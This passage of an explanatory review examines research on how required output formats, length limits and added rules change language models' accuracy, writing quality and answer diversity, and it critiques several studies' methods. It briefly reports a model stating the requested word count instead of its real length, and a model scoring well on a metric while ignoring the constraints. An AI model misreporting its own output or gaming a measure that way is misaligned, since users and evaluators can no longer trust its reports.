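For the open models, requesting the format in the prompt reduced accuracy more than enforcing it with constrained decoding. A prompt with the format's grammar and examples lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and constrained decoding lowered it by another 1.6. Better sampling methods could recover at most those 1.6 points. This also helps to explain why Kurt, who mostly compared results with and without constrained decoding while requesting JSON in both cases, found no harm.

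Across all versions of the prompt, constrained decoding raised the share of valid outputs from 55.7% to 92.2%, so a developer whose program needs valid output may think it is worth giving up the 1.6 points.

Software that enforces a format can also hurt performance. GPT-5.4-nano did well when the prompt only requested XML, but with enforced XML its mathematics score fell from 88.9% to 29.5%. It filled the answer field with phrases such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of solving the problem. Enforced JSON did not cause a similar drop, and the older GPT-5-nano handled the same XML prompt well. Lee and colleagues suspect that OpenAI trained the newer model on enforced JSON and that the skill did not carry over to other formats.

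The three newer closed models performed almost as well when the prompt only requested a format, and GPT-5.4-nano and Grok 4.1 Fast improved on logic puzzles. In manual checks of those puzzles, the free answers mostly contained real reasoning errors, so the gains probably aren't an artefact of marking. A field for reasoning may have led these models to work through the clues more carefully. But three models, none of them its maker's strongest, are too few to show that closed models in general no longer have the problem.

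Marking errors distorted the mathematics scores at first. The original program failed to recognise some correct answers, such as "10%" where the key had "10", and it missed more of them in formatted text than in free text. When a model judge compared the answers with the key instead, the average loss in mathematics shrank from 10.1 to 6.6 points. A study that uses a simple program to find answers may therefore overstate the loss by half.

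Shorter answers are at best part of the reason that asking for a format can lead to wrong answers. Formatted answers do tend to be shorter, as do answers under word bans. In 71% of the pairs, the formatted answer had fewer tokens than the free one, and the median difference was 162 tokens. But correct answers most often became wrong where the length changed most, whether the answer got shorter or longer.

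The researchers also report that about 24% of correct free answers became wrong when the prompt requested a format. Accuracy still fell by only about 4 points, so many wrong answers must also have become right. Most of the 24% is probably the same ordinary variation between answers that inflated the claim counts under word bans.

### Writing and variety

Many users want a letter or an article, which, unlike a mathematics problem, has no single correct answer. When Lee and colleagues asked five models to write in LaTeX, a model judge, GPT-5.2, scored all five lower, by 4.8 to 15.7 points out of 100. The LaTeX commands and backslashes themselves might have lowered the scores, so the researchers removed the markup and had the judge score the remaining prose. The scores still fell by 4.0 to 16.1 points.

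Most of the loss therefore comes from the writing itself, although removing the markup reduced Qwen3-8B's loss from 13.7 to 10.1 points. With two-pass generation, the losses in the stripped prose ranged from 0.5 to 6.9 points, so at least part of the damage was avoidable.

A format may also make answers more alike, which a test of accuracy can't detect. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) reports on requests with many equally good answers, such as "Name a tree". Even without a format, 94% of the answers to that request were "oak". When the prompt requested a data format, the average surprisal of the answers, a measure of how unusual they are, fell from 1.80 to 1.58 bits, so the typical answer became about 16% more common. Only 6 of the 44 models changed significantly when analysed individually, all towards the most popular answers. The effect could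 make JSON a poor choice for tasks such as brainstorming product names.

### Long forms and limits on length

Most of the schemas so far had only two fields, but real ones can be much longer. Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, had four models answer mathematics problems using a JSON schema that took 1,774 characters to describe. Each model had to restate the problem, estimate its difficulty, list every value with its unit and role, name likely pitfalls, check each step, and then give the answer.

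Such a form sets a format and also demands extra content, so Fan added a control prompt that asked for nearly the same content in ordinary prose. The difference in results between the short prompt and the detailed prose prompt shows the effect of the extra content, and the difference between detailed prose and JSON shows the effect of the format. The table gives results from June 2026 on 100 of the hardest problems in a standard set, averaged over three runs.

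| Model | Short prompt, free text | Detailed prose | Long JSON form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

JSON did not hurt Sonnet's score, but Haiku, which did just as well in free text, lost 36 points. Most of Haiku's loss came from Fan's limit of 2,048 tokens per response, which cut off 49% of its JSON responses. Of those 49 responses, 45 were wrong. With a limit of 8,192 tokens, Haiku scored 84.0% in JSON, which is 4.7 points below its free-text score and slightly above its score for detailed prose under the smaller limit. A fair test would give detailed prose the larger limit too, and might show that the JSON format does no harm.

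Sonnet had more room to spare because its reasoning is shorter. On problems that both models solved in free text, Sonnet used a median of 94 tokens and Haiku used 665.

GPT-4o-mini lost 28 points without reaching the limit, and raising the limit barely helped. It lost about 9 points when it had to supply the same details in prose, so the format accounts for about 19. Fan attributes those 19 to competition for capacity, arguing that tracking brackets, field order and quotation marks uses part of the same process that does the mathematics, and that a weaker model has no capacity to spare.

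A second experiment suggests that brackets and quotation marks may not be the main problem. Fan varied the size of the schema and gave the models the same 100 problems. The free scores differ slightly from those above because they come from separate runs.

| What the JSON had to contain | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| No JSON (free text) | 86.0% | 56.3% | 59.0% |
| Only the answer | 89.7% | 17.0% | 53.7% |
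| Reasoning, then the answer | 90.3% | 58.7% | 58.3% |
| Approach, separate steps, answer | 86.0% | 54.3% | 47.1% |
| The long form | 55.3% | 42.3% | 36.3% |

With one field for reasoning and one for the answer, JSON barely reduced these three models' performance. Performance fell further as the form grew, but its length, number of fields and nesting all increased together, as Fan concedes, so the experiment can't show which of them caused the decline. The result is still useful to developers, because many fields in a long form, such as an estimate of the problem's difficulty, contribute nothing to the answer.

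It is uncertain whether Sonnet copes with long forms reliably. It scored 93% with the long form in Fan's original run, but 60% and 63% when Fan later repeated the test. Fan blames a change in the provider's systems, but Sonnet's scores in the other conditions stayed stable, and it would be odd for such a change to affect only the long form. Somebody would need to repeat the test to settle the question.

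Fan also tested a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.7, on 133 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. Its score fell from 96.2% in free text to 91.0% in JSON, a difference of only seven problems. Opus solved ten problems only in free text and three only in JSON. If the format made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 9% of the time (p = 0.092).

On 198 graduate-level science questions, the loss was 4.0 points, again too small to be statistically significant. Fan got a significant result by pooling the two tests (p = 0.024), but decided to pool them after seeing the data. Adding a third, much harder test made the pooled result non-significant (p = 0.17). The Opus results are a reason to test strong models on harder problems, but they don't establish that JSON hurts those models.

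### Reasoning first and formatting afterwards

Unlike the losses with long forms, GPT-4o's fall to 17% with the answer-only schema happened because the model had nowhere to write intermediate steps. A model does a limited amount of computation for each token, so it solves a long problem by writing out such steps and building on them.

*CRANE* (Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical explanation of this effect. Lee and colleagues summarise its proof as showing that a model whose grammar allows only a finite set of answers, with no tokens for reasoning, can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. Roughly, these are problems that a fixed number of layers of simple parallel operations can solve, however long the input is. Problems that require a long chain of dependent steps probably lie outside this class.

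The remedy is to add grammar rules that let the model reason before it gives the formatted answer. According to the theory, such rules can always preserve the model's reasoning ability. Banerjee and colleagues report improvements of up to 10% over both ordinary constrained decoding and free generation on difficult symbolic reasoning tests.

Commercial systems can create the same problem by accident. Many developers use function calling, in which the model fills in the inputs for a piece of code. When Fan forced GPT-4o-mini to call a function on each of 100 math problems, it wrote the inputs without any reasoning, and its score fell from 60% to 10%. When the model could choose whether to call the function, it did so on only 8 problems and scored 57%.

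Some models can also reason in a hidden scratchpad before they write the visible answer. Lee and colleagues found that, with the scratchpad on, the open models did about as well with a required format as without one in mathematics and science. In writing tasks, the scratchpad didn't close the gap between formatted and unformatted answers, and sometimes widened it. This is probably because the scratchpad contains the solution to a mathematics problem but not a finished draft of an article, so the model still has to compose the article in LaTeX.

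Two-pass generation was safer than thinking. Compared with writing formatted answers in one pass, it significantly improved 42 of 72 combinations of model, test and format and worsened 2, while thinking improved 43 and worsened 11.

Two-pass answers sometimes scored higher than the free answers they came from. On the science questions, for example, OLMo-3.1-32B gained about 8 points over its free score. The second pass must therefore have corrected or completed some answers, so not all of the improvement comes from separating reasoning from formatting. The second pass also roughly doubles the number of tokens and makes the user wait longer.

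A cheaper method puts both stages in one response. Fan told the models to solve the problem in ordinary language and then add the JSON. Haiku scored 89.0% in free text, 54.3% when it reasoned inside the long form, and 82.0% with this method, which recovered 80% of the loss. GPT-4o-mini scored 59.6%, 37.4% and 56.7% in the same three conditions, recovering 87%. GPT-4o scored slightly higher with this method than in free text.

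But the prompt that delayed the JSON also asked for a much shorter schema. Haiku had scored 86.0% on the medium-sized schema without any delay, so the shorter schema alone could explain its recovery. The evidence that the delay itself helped is stronger for GPT-4o-mini, which scored only 47.1% on the medium-sized schema. Testing the same schema with and without the delay would separate the two effects.

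### Why some studies find no loss

Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) report in *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models* that output format had no causal effect on GPT-4o's accuracy in 43 of 48 scenarios. They asked the model the same questions with and without requiring JSON, XML or YAML, using several versions of the instructions, and tested whether its accuracy differed significantly.

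The figure of 48 overstates the evidence, because the researchers counted each of 24 comparisons (eight tasks in three formats) twice, once for each of two significance thresholds. At the usual 5% threshold, two of the 24 showed an effect of the format, and chance would produce about one. JSON lowered accuracy on the object-swapping task from 99.2% to 96.5%, and YAML raised it on the last-letter task from 94.0% to 97.7%.

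A nonsignificant result also doesn't prove there was no effect. On questions about running computer systems, GPT-4o scored 25% in free text and 33% in JSON, and even this difference was not significant. The study gives good reason to think the format made little difference on most of the tasks, but its tests could have missed moderate gains or losses.

This is compatible with the large losses elsewhere, because Yuan and colleagues used a schema that does little harm, with only two fields and the reasoning before the answer. GPT-4o also lost nothing under this arrangement in Fan's experiment, although the problems were much harder. With other schemas in that experiment, the same model lost 14 points when it had to fill in the long form and 39 when it could write only the answer.

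Task difficulty also matters. GPT-4o scored above 90% on three of the eight tasks in free text, and distraction probably does less harm when a model can solve the problem easily. On GSM8K, where all of Fan's models scored at least 90% in free text, even the long form caused no significant loss. The subject can matter too. On multiple-choice questions, Haiku gained 15 points from JSON in law, where the form made it consider each option, but lost 13 in physics, where it had to derive the answer step by step. Both figures come from a single run with 100 questions per subject.

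The token limit explains most of Haiku's loss in mathematics, so a result from one application may not apply to another with a different limit, even if the model and output format are the same. Raising the limit may remove a loss that looks like a failure of reasoning.

In *The Format Tax*, open models lost accuracy with a short schema that left room for reasoning, while three newer closed models did not. Lee and colleagues can't tell whether the closed models benefit from special training, more general training or their size. Instruction tuning may be part of the problem, as it seems to be with word bans. Schall and de Melo tested 11 models in *The Hidden Cost of Structure* and found that constrained decoding often helped base models but frequently made instruction-tuned models worse at text-generation tasks. If tuning causes the weakness, different tuning might remove it, and may already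 have done so in the closed models.

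## Length limits

Unlike a JSON field, which can hold an answer of any length, a 50-word limit rules out a 300-word answer. Length limits therefore often make answers unavoidably less helpful, and how much less depends on the kind of limit.

A maximum, such as "at most 50 words", forces the writer to leave out whatever doesn't fit. A minimum, such as "at least 1,000 words", makes the answer worse only if the writer has too little to say and must pad. Every answer of exactly 50 words also satisfies "at most 50" and "at least 50", so the best answer under the exact count can't be better than the best answer under either looser rule. It is rarely much worse, because a writer with a good 47-word answer can usually add three words. An exact count is difficult for a model because it has to keep track of the number of words.

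Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *LIFEBench*, tested 26 models on all three kinds of limit. They combined 360 tasks in English and Chinese with ten lengths from 16 to 8,192 words (characters in Chinese). For exact counts, they scored each answer by its relative deviation d from the target:

d = (length of the answer − target) / target

score = 100 × e^(5d) if the answer is too short, and 100 × e^(−2d) otherwise

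An answer that is 10% too short scores 61, and one that is 10% too long scores 82, because users can delete extra text more easily than they can write missing text. Similar formulas apply to maximum and minimum lengths. The table gives average scores for five of the models.

| Model | Exact count | Maximum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 75.4 | 99.5 | 97.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.0 | 96.1 | 95.5 |
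| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.4 | 96.8 | 90.1 |
| GPT-4o | 49.1 | 97.0 | 72.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38.1 | 82.3 | 71.8 |

Only three of the 26 models reached 60 for exact counts, while 19 scored above 90 for maximums. The high scores for maximums are weak evidence that a model gives useful answers, since a two-word reply would satisfy every maximum in the test.

### Short answers and accuracy

A request for brevity can make an answer wrong as well as incomplete. *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers* (Dora, 2025) reports the first results of Phare, a benchmark from Giskard, which sells security tools for AI systems. Giskard tested models from eight AI developers with neutral instructions and with instructions such as "answer this question briefly". Most models' resistance to hallucination (presenting invented information as fact) fell when they were told to be brief, by 20% in the worst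 cases.

Dora argues that a model needs space to rebut a false premise. One test question, for example, concerns an agreement between France and Italy that never existed. A good answer has to say so and explain the error. In Dora's view, a model without room for this must either invent a short answer or seem unhelpful.

But "There was no such agreement" is only five words long. It is less informative than a full correction, which is unavoidable under a tight limit, but the model does not have to invent an answer. The explanation also fits only part of the benchmark, because the hallucination tests in *Phare* (2025) include the misuse of software tools, where there may be nothing to rebut.

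In other cases, brevity seems to make answers more accurate. In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, Hakim (2026) tested 31 models on 1,485 standard problems and found 115 on which small models did better than large ones. Hakim then gave these problems to four large and three small models with a limit of 50 words for mathematics and 10 for reading comprehension. The large models' accuracy rose from 40.2% to 66.5%, while the small models' accuracy fell by 3.1 points. Hakim concludes that large models tend to introduce errors by elaborating too much.

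The gain is hard to interpret because Hakim chose problems that large models had failed under one particular prompt. Almost any change of prompt might improve scores on such a set, since they could hardly fall. A fairer test would apply the word limit to all 1,485 problems and include a reworded prompt without a limit. The large models overtook the small ones on two of the five tests, but the selected set had only 13 problems from one of these and 11 from the other. Hakim also calls the narrowing of the gap an upper bound, because the four large models were chosen partly for their tendency to overelaborate.

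Brevity did not help on the reading test, where the small models' lead grew from 23.5 to 24.3 points. Hakim suggests that these questions require the model to connect several sentences, so the extra text helps. Extra text also helps with harder mathematics. *From Long to Short* (2025) limited how many steps Llama-3.1-8B could take on competition problems. As the limit tightened, wrong answers became more common among the short solutions. A JSON schema with no field for reasoning has a similar effect.

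Frontier models may be sensitive to such limits too. In April 2026, Anthropic added a rule to the system prompt (the standing instructions) of its programming assistant Claude Code. The rule limited text between tool calls (the model's uses of other software) to 25 words, and final responses to 100 words "unless the task requires more detail". According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, several weeks of internal testing had found no harm. After users complained about worse responses, the company ran broader tests, removing one line of the prompt at a time. One test showed a 3% drop for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the rule four days after introducing it.

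A 3% drop on one test is weak evidence of general harm, but it is surprising for such a mild rule. The rule did not limit the length of the code and allowed longer final responses when the task needed them, so following it should have required almost no loss in performance. Anthropic does not explain the drop, but perhaps the models use the text between tool calls to plan their next step.

### Limits that compete with a request for detail

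A model may also exceed a limit because another part of the prompt asks for a long answer. In *Separating Constraint Compliance from Semantic Accuracy*, Baxi (2025) had nine models explain eight concepts, such as photosynthesis and impressionism, in exactly 35 words. Three other models scored each explanation separately on whether it met the word count and whether it explained the concept correctly.

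In this benchmark, Baxi had a model compress prompts of about 135 words to as few as two, while the required answer length stayed at 35 words. Average compliance was 8.0 out of 10 with the full prompt, 6.5 with a prompt of about 27 words, and 8.1 with one of about two words. Accuracy improved slightly as the prompts got longer.

Baxi concludes that compliance and accuracy are independent, because the correlation between them was weak and not statistically significant (r = 0.193, p = 0.084). But the accuracy scores were unreliable, which would make any real relationship look much weaker. On a scale from 0 (what chance would produce) to 1 (perfect), the judges' agreement was 0.90 for compliance but only 0.25 for accuracy.

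In an experiment with the 27-word prompts, Baxi removed what the paper calls "helpfulness signals", and compliance rose from 0.06–0.26 to 0.96–1.00 on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-5's explanation of impressionism shrank from 149 words to 24. Baxi describes this as an ablation of RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), which rewards a model for answers people prefer, and concludes that this training is the main cause of the violations.

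However, Baxi's experiment removed phrases from the system prompt that encouraged "comprehensive", "detailed" and "helpful" responses, and did not retrain any model. The original prompt asked for both a detailed answer and a 35-word answer, and the models complied with the word limit much better once the request for detail was gone. RLHF may well make models wordy, but this experiment can't show it because it didn't compare versions of a model with and without that training.

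The size of the improvement is also doubtful. The 24-word answer is 11 words short of the target, which should earn 4 or 5 points out of 10 under Baxi's scoring rules. Yet GPT-5's average after the change was a perfect 1.00, so the judges seem to have treated 35 words as a maximum. The main results give an average of 6.5 out of 10 for prompts of this length, but the experiment's averages before the change were below 0.3 out of 1. The paper's lists of models also don't match.

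Baxi reports only compliance for the changed prompts, which is the larger gap in what the experiment shows about the trade-off. The 24-word explanation of impressionism is correct, but the accuracy of the other answers is unknown. The experiment is still useful to developers whose chatbots ignore length limits, because they can check whether the system prompt also asks for thorough answers.

### Why exact counts are hard

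A model writing in a single pass can't write a draft, count the words and adjust it to exactly 50, the way a person would. It has to track its word count as it writes and make its last sentence end on the fiftieth word. It also writes in tokens, and the number of tokens doesn't match the number of words.

Xie and Lee (2025), in *Prompt-Based One-Shot Exact Length-Controlled Generation with LLMs*, attribute models' difficulty with length limits to the attention mechanism, which draws on earlier text but does not keep an explicit running total. They gave 11 models sentences of one to ten words and asked for the number of "tokens" in each. The models were right at least 95% of the time for one or two words, but less than 20% of the time for ten. These figures may understate the models' ability to count, because a model could reasonably have taken "tokens" to mean something other than words.

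Models can learn to keep some kinds of count. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in fixed-width text. They found that the model keeps a running count of characters by adding up token lengths, then estimates how much room remains on the line. They also found character sequences that disrupt the count. A line is much shorter than an article, so this ability may not extend to a target of several hundred words.

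Models are often wrong about the length of their own answers. When Zhang and colleagues asked models to add a word count to each text, the typical model exceeded short targets and undercounted its words, but fell short of long targets and overcounted them. GLM-4-9B-Chat gave the requested number as its count, regardless of the actual length.

To meet a length limit, Xie and Lee have the model write a number before each word, counting down from the target length to zero. Software then deletes the numbers. They tested this on 175 requests and used o4-mini to judge the quality of the answers.

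| Model | Exact length, plain request | Exact length, countdown | Quality, plain request | Quality, countdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 9.7% | 74.9% | 4.84 | 4.06 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6.3% | 33.1% | 5.36 | 4.17 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 8.6% | 73.7% | 5.73 | 5.03 |
| GPT-4o | 7.4% | 63.4% | 5.24 | 5.22 |
| Qwen3-8B | 2.3% | 40.6% | 3.65 | 3.98 |

The paper's abstract claims that GPT-4.1 exceeds 95% with no loss of quality, but its detailed results contradict both claims. Quality fell by 0.8 points for GPT-4.1 and by 1.2 for GPT-4.1-mini, but it hardly changed for GPT-4o and rose slightly for Qwen3-8B, so a countdown does not always make answers worse.

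Much of GPT-4.1's loss in quality was avoidable. When it wrote a free draft and then revised it with the countdown, all in one response, 66.9% of its answers had the exact length and quality rose to 5.33, higher than with the plain request. Asking the model to try again with its earlier attempts still in view gave 67.4% and a quality of 5.78, but took about eight extra model calls per answer. These quality averages include answers that missed the target length, so they give only a rough estimate of the avoidable loss, but they suggest that the exact lengths did not require the lower quality.

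Many users don't need such precision. Most of the professionals Liu and colleagues surveyed wanted only an approximate match for length, and GPT-4.1 missed the target by about ten words on average, or 6%, with the plain request. Qwen3-8B hit the exact length far more often with a countdown, but its average error grew from 23 words to 464, presumably because a few answers were far too long.

### Minimum lengths and long texts

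As targets grow, models increasingly write too little. When Zhang and colleagues asked for 8,192 words, more than 10% of responses, averaged across the models, were refusals or stopped early. They then asked for at least 32,768 words, or close to the model's maximum output if that was smaller. Only two of the 26 models met this target, even in the longest quarter of their answers.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether quality holds up in longer texts by having GPT-4o score English answers written to exact length targets. They told it to ignore the length limit and rate each answer from 0 to 10 on relevance, accuracy, coherence, clarity, and breadth and depth. The table shows the average of the five scores for each of four models.

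| Model | 1,024 words requested | 4,096 words | 8,192 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 9.16 | 8.79 | 9.19 |
| GPT-4o | 9.27 | 9.04 | 8.99 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.16 | 7.40 | 6.91 |
| o3-mini | 8.69 | 8.23 | 4.66 |

For most models, quality was poor at the shortest target lengths, peaked at 512 or 1,024 words, and then fell by less than a point at longer ones. Quality collapsed for o3-mini, the best model overall at meeting exact lengths, largely because of refusals. Zhang and colleagues conclude that following a length limit generally doesn't reduce quality, and that quality drops in longer texts because models have limited ability to write them.

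The scores are weaker evidence than they appear, because the judge ignored length and many models fell far short of the longest targets. A 9 on a request for 8,192 words may therefore have gone to a good text of 2,000 words. GPT-4o also scored each answer on its own, a method that greatly understated the losses from word bans. The averages apparently rest on only about 20 answers per length. Xie and Lee later tried the countdown on the same benchmark and raised GPT-4.1's share of answers with the exact length from 4.5% to 39.1%, but they did not measure the quality of those texts.

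Zhang and colleagues found some direct evidence of padding. Several open models sometimes wrote more than 8,192 words, and many of these outputs consisted of meaningless repetition. But the benchmark can't show how models pad when a question needs only a short answer, because its designers chose tasks that suit both short and long answers and left out yes-or-no and simple factual questions. Asking for 1,000 words on the correct water pressure for a boiler would test this better.

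### How much of the cost is necessary

The loss of helpfulness that a maximum length makes unavoidable depends on how much of a normal answer the user needs. In *Legal Research Bench* (2026), expert reference answers to legal questions average 536 words, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote about 2,320. The extra text was mostly headings, background and legal points that nobody disputed. GPT-5.5 had the second-highest share of fully correct answers with only about 990 words. A limit of 1,000 words would therefore probably make only a small loss unavoidable for these questions, although the models that wrote more also tended to do better.

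The pattern is similar in questions about the languages engineers use to design computer chips. *When LLMs Over-Answer* (2026) classed 65.7% of model answers as redundant, compared with 4.4% of the human answers that the questioners had accepted. Nearly half of the model answers also omitted something from the accepted answer, so greater completeness does not explain their length. Still, the model answers were more readable in 58.3% of cases, and a strict limit could remove some of the headings and explanations that make them easier to follow.

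Very short answers can also be harder to check. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026), people judged whether a model's answers were right more accurately when the answers were medium-length than when they were short. Long answers brought no comparable benefit. A length limit that leaves room for the conclusion but not the reasons for it may therefore make an answer harder to check, an effect that a correctness score does not measure.

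None of these studies measures how quickly the unavoidable loss of quality grows as the limit shrinks. Researchers could measure this by asking experts for the best possible answers to the same questions in 400, 200, 100 and 50 words, and having other experts grade the content. An exact count is unlikely to cause a large unavoidable loss when a maximum of the same length would leave enough room, and a minimum causes none when the subject can fill it. Under those conditions, almost all of the loss is avoidable.

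## Adding constraints to problems the model already solves

When added rules make a model's answer worse, it is usually hard to tell how much of the loss was necessary, because nobody can observe the best answer that follows the rules. Qi and colleagues (January 2026) avoid this problem by adding only rules that the model's own correct answer already satisfied. The model has therefore shown that it can solve the task within the rules, but it still often fails once the prompt states them. Some of these failures come from how the test selects its tasks.

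### How SustainScore works

Their measure, SustainScore, takes four steps.

1. The model attempts every task in a standard set, and the researchers keep only the tasks it solves.
2. They turn five properties of each correct answer into rules, one each for length, keywords, method, style and structure. Small scripts extract the length and keyword rules, and another model, Qwen3-32B, writes the other three.
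3. They add the five rules to the original prompt in random order.
4. The model answers again, and they check whether it still solves the task.

One example is a school math problem about how many crabs three people own together. The added constraints ban the word "metal" and require at least 18 sentences and a step-by-step calculation under clear headings. The model could meet all of them by repeating its first answer.

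Let S be the set of tasks the model solved without added rules. For a task x with added rules C, let J(x, C) be 1 if the model still solves the task and 0 otherwise.

SustainScore = (sum of J(x, C) over all tasks in S) / (number of tasks in S)

Usefulness here means correctness. The rules are extracted from the model's first answer, which was correct, so following them need not make the new answer less correct. This depends on extracting the rules accurately. In a manual check of 200 rules, 195 matched the original answer.

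### Results by task and model

Qi and colleagues tested 21 models on 1,000 mathematics problems, 1,200 multi-hop questions (which require combining several facts) and just over 300 programming tasks. For six of these models, the table shows the share of previously solved tasks that they solved again with constraints added, and the share of individual constraints they satisfied on IFEval.

| Model | IFEval | Mathematics | Multi-hop questions | Code | Average of the three |
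|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.5% | 96.7% | 85.0% | 92.6% | 91.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 94.0% | 97.8% | 83.2% | 84.7% | 88.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92.9% | 84.5% | 73.0% | 86.6% | 81.4% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 90.9% | 94.3% | 83.6% | 50.8% | 76.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 80.6% | 86.5% | 58.4% | 51.2% | 65.4% |
| GLM-Z1-32B | 90.5% | 89.9% | 66.5% | 38.2% | 64.9% |

Even a model that followed most constraints had these losses. GPT-4.1-mini followed 90.9% of the constraints in IFEval. Without added rules, it solved as many programming tasks as Claude Sonnet 4.5, but it failed almost half of those tasks with the rules.

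### How much of the loss is chance

These scores overstate the harm, because a model that has to solve the same tasks twice will fail some of them the second time by chance. The researchers set the models to pick the most probable token at every step, so an identical prompt should give nearly the same answer. But almost any change in wording can make a model fail a problem that it only just solves.

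Suppose a model always solves five of ten problems and solves the other five under half of all possible wordings. It solves about 7.5 problems with the first wording. With a new wording it solves about 6.25 of those again, which gives a score of 83%, even though neither wording is better than the other. It would probably also solve some problems that it failed the first time, but SustainScore leaves those out, so they can't offset the losses. In general, if the model solves problem i with probability pᵢ under a random wording, the expected score without any harm is

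(p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²) / (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ)

Qi and colleagues ran a control that gives a rough idea of this loss. They padded the mathematics problems to the length of the constrained prompts without changing their meaning, and describe the resulting drop as negligible. For Qwen2.5-7B, however, the score fell to 92.7% with padding and 86.5% with the rules. Of the total loss of 13.5 points, 7.3 therefore appeared without any added rule, which leaves 6.2 for the rules. The same subtraction for all six models in the control gives:

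| Model | Padded prompt | With the five rules | Loss from padding | Further loss with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.7% | 86.5% | 7.3 points | 6.2 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92.6% | 87.2% | 7.4 | 5.4 |
| Nemotron-14B | 95.7% | 91.1% | 4.3 | 4.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 93.2% | 90.3% | 6.8 | 2.9 |
| GLM-Z1-32B | 97.9% | 89.9% | 2.1 | 8.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 95.5% | 91.3% | 4.5 | 4.2 |

On average, about half of the loss in mathematics was not due to the constraints. Padding may cause some loss itself, so the control doesn't measure chance exactly. Several light rewordings of each problem would give a better estimate.

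The tests with a single rule show an effect in the same direction. The table shows averages for the 15 smaller models. The last column averages their individual scores with all five rules.

| Task | Length | Keyword | Style | Method | Structure | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 87.5% | 89.0% | 89.6% | 90.4% | 90.3% | 87.0% |
| Multi-hop questions | 70.1% | 73.2% | 74.2% | 74.9% | 77.4% | 68.4% |
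| Code | 73.9% | 70.0% | 83.0% | 86.9% | 87.4% | 63.9% |

In mathematics, adding one rule reduced the share of problems solved nearly as much as adding five. With five rules, 87% of the problems were still solved, compared with the roughly 57% expected if each rule caused failures independently. The same borderline problems probably fail whichever rule the researchers add.

Code is different, because all five rules together reduced performance much more than the structure rule alone. Even if the entire loss under the structure rule were due to chance, the other rules would account for more than 20 additional points of loss.

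The multi-hop scores are the hardest to interpret because they have no padded control and the models answered few of these questions correctly to begin with. Qwen2.5-7B got only 18.8% right, so many of its successes may have been borderline.

Chance also affects how the measured loss changes as rules are added. Qi and colleagues required eight models to include between 1 and 16 keywords in their mathematics answers. On average, the models included over 94% of the keywords but solved only 84% of the problems they had solved before. Most of the decline came within the first five keywords, and then the scores levelled off. Chance contributes to this early decline because the loss it causes appears as soon as the prompt changes and need not grow with more keywords.

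The researchers also tried putting the rules first, telling the model to prioritize correctness over the rules, and telling it to think before writing a compliant answer. None of these changes helped consistently. Llama-3.1-8B's score rose from 87.2% to 90.0% when it was told to prioritize correctness, while GLM-Z1-32B's fell from 89.9% to 77.9% when it was told to think first.

### What goes wrong in the failed answers

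Qi and colleagues read 50 failed answers and divided them into reasoning errors and output specification errors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made a reasoning error on the crab problem. It correctly worked out that the three people had 40, 36 and 46 crabs, but gave the total as 86, which leaves out the 36. Its answer also included a section checking the result.

In an output specification error, the core solution is right but the answer misses a requirement of the original task, such as including a unit. A strict marking program counts these answers as failures, just as such programs rejected some correct answers in the tests of required formats. In mathematics, models that answered directly made more reasoning errors, while models that wrote out their reasoning first often made output specification errors.

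The code example shows that a solution with correct logic can still fail a test. Gemini 2.5 Flash had to write a C function named `are_intervals_intersecting`, and an added rule required the word "close" in a function or variable name. The model named the function `are_close_intervals_intersecting`. Its logic was correct, but a program that calls the function by its required name would not find it. The model could have met both requirements by putting "close" in a variable name, but the mistake has little to do with its ability to solve the problem.

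Qi and colleagues report the frequency of each error type only for mathematics, so the share of code failures that involve renamed functions is unknown. It could be large, since the keyword rule hurt performance on code more than any other single rule.

They also examined whether failing models pay too much attention to the rules. At each step of writing, they identified the smallest set of tokens that received half of the model's attention, and calculated

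attention score = (share of constraint tokens in that set) / (share of constraint tokens in the whole context)

If the rules make up 10% of the context and 20% of the most-attended tokens, the score is 2. In seven models, failed mathematics answers had higher scores than successful ones at most steps, and the gap widened towards the end. This is a correlation. Attention to the rules may disrupt the reasoning, but a model might also attend more to the rules because its solution has already gone wrong, or because the rules are hard to satisfy. Artificially reducing attention to the rules and checking whether answers improve would help separate these explanations.

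Based on their mathematics results, the researchers also suggest that training on long written reasoning makes models more fragile under constraints. In mathematics, models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning generally kept less of their performance than ordinary instruction-tuned models, but the code results show the opposite. After constraints were added, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B still solved 92.1% of the programming tasks it had solved before, compared with 55.9% for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Three other pairs of similar size show the same pattern.

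SustainScore also doesn't check whether the second answer satisfies the added constraints, so a model can score well by ignoring them. Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, trained by rewarding correct answers, kept 95.8% of its mathematics performance but satisfied only 52.8% of IFEval's constraints.

### Whether training for reasoning lowers compliance

Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, scored both correctness and compliance. Their benchmark, MathIF, adds one to three checkable constraints to 420 mathematics problems, from primary school exercises to competition questions. They tested 23 reasoning models, which work through a problem at length in writing before they answer. The table gives the compliance rate per prompt and the share of correct final answers for five of these models.

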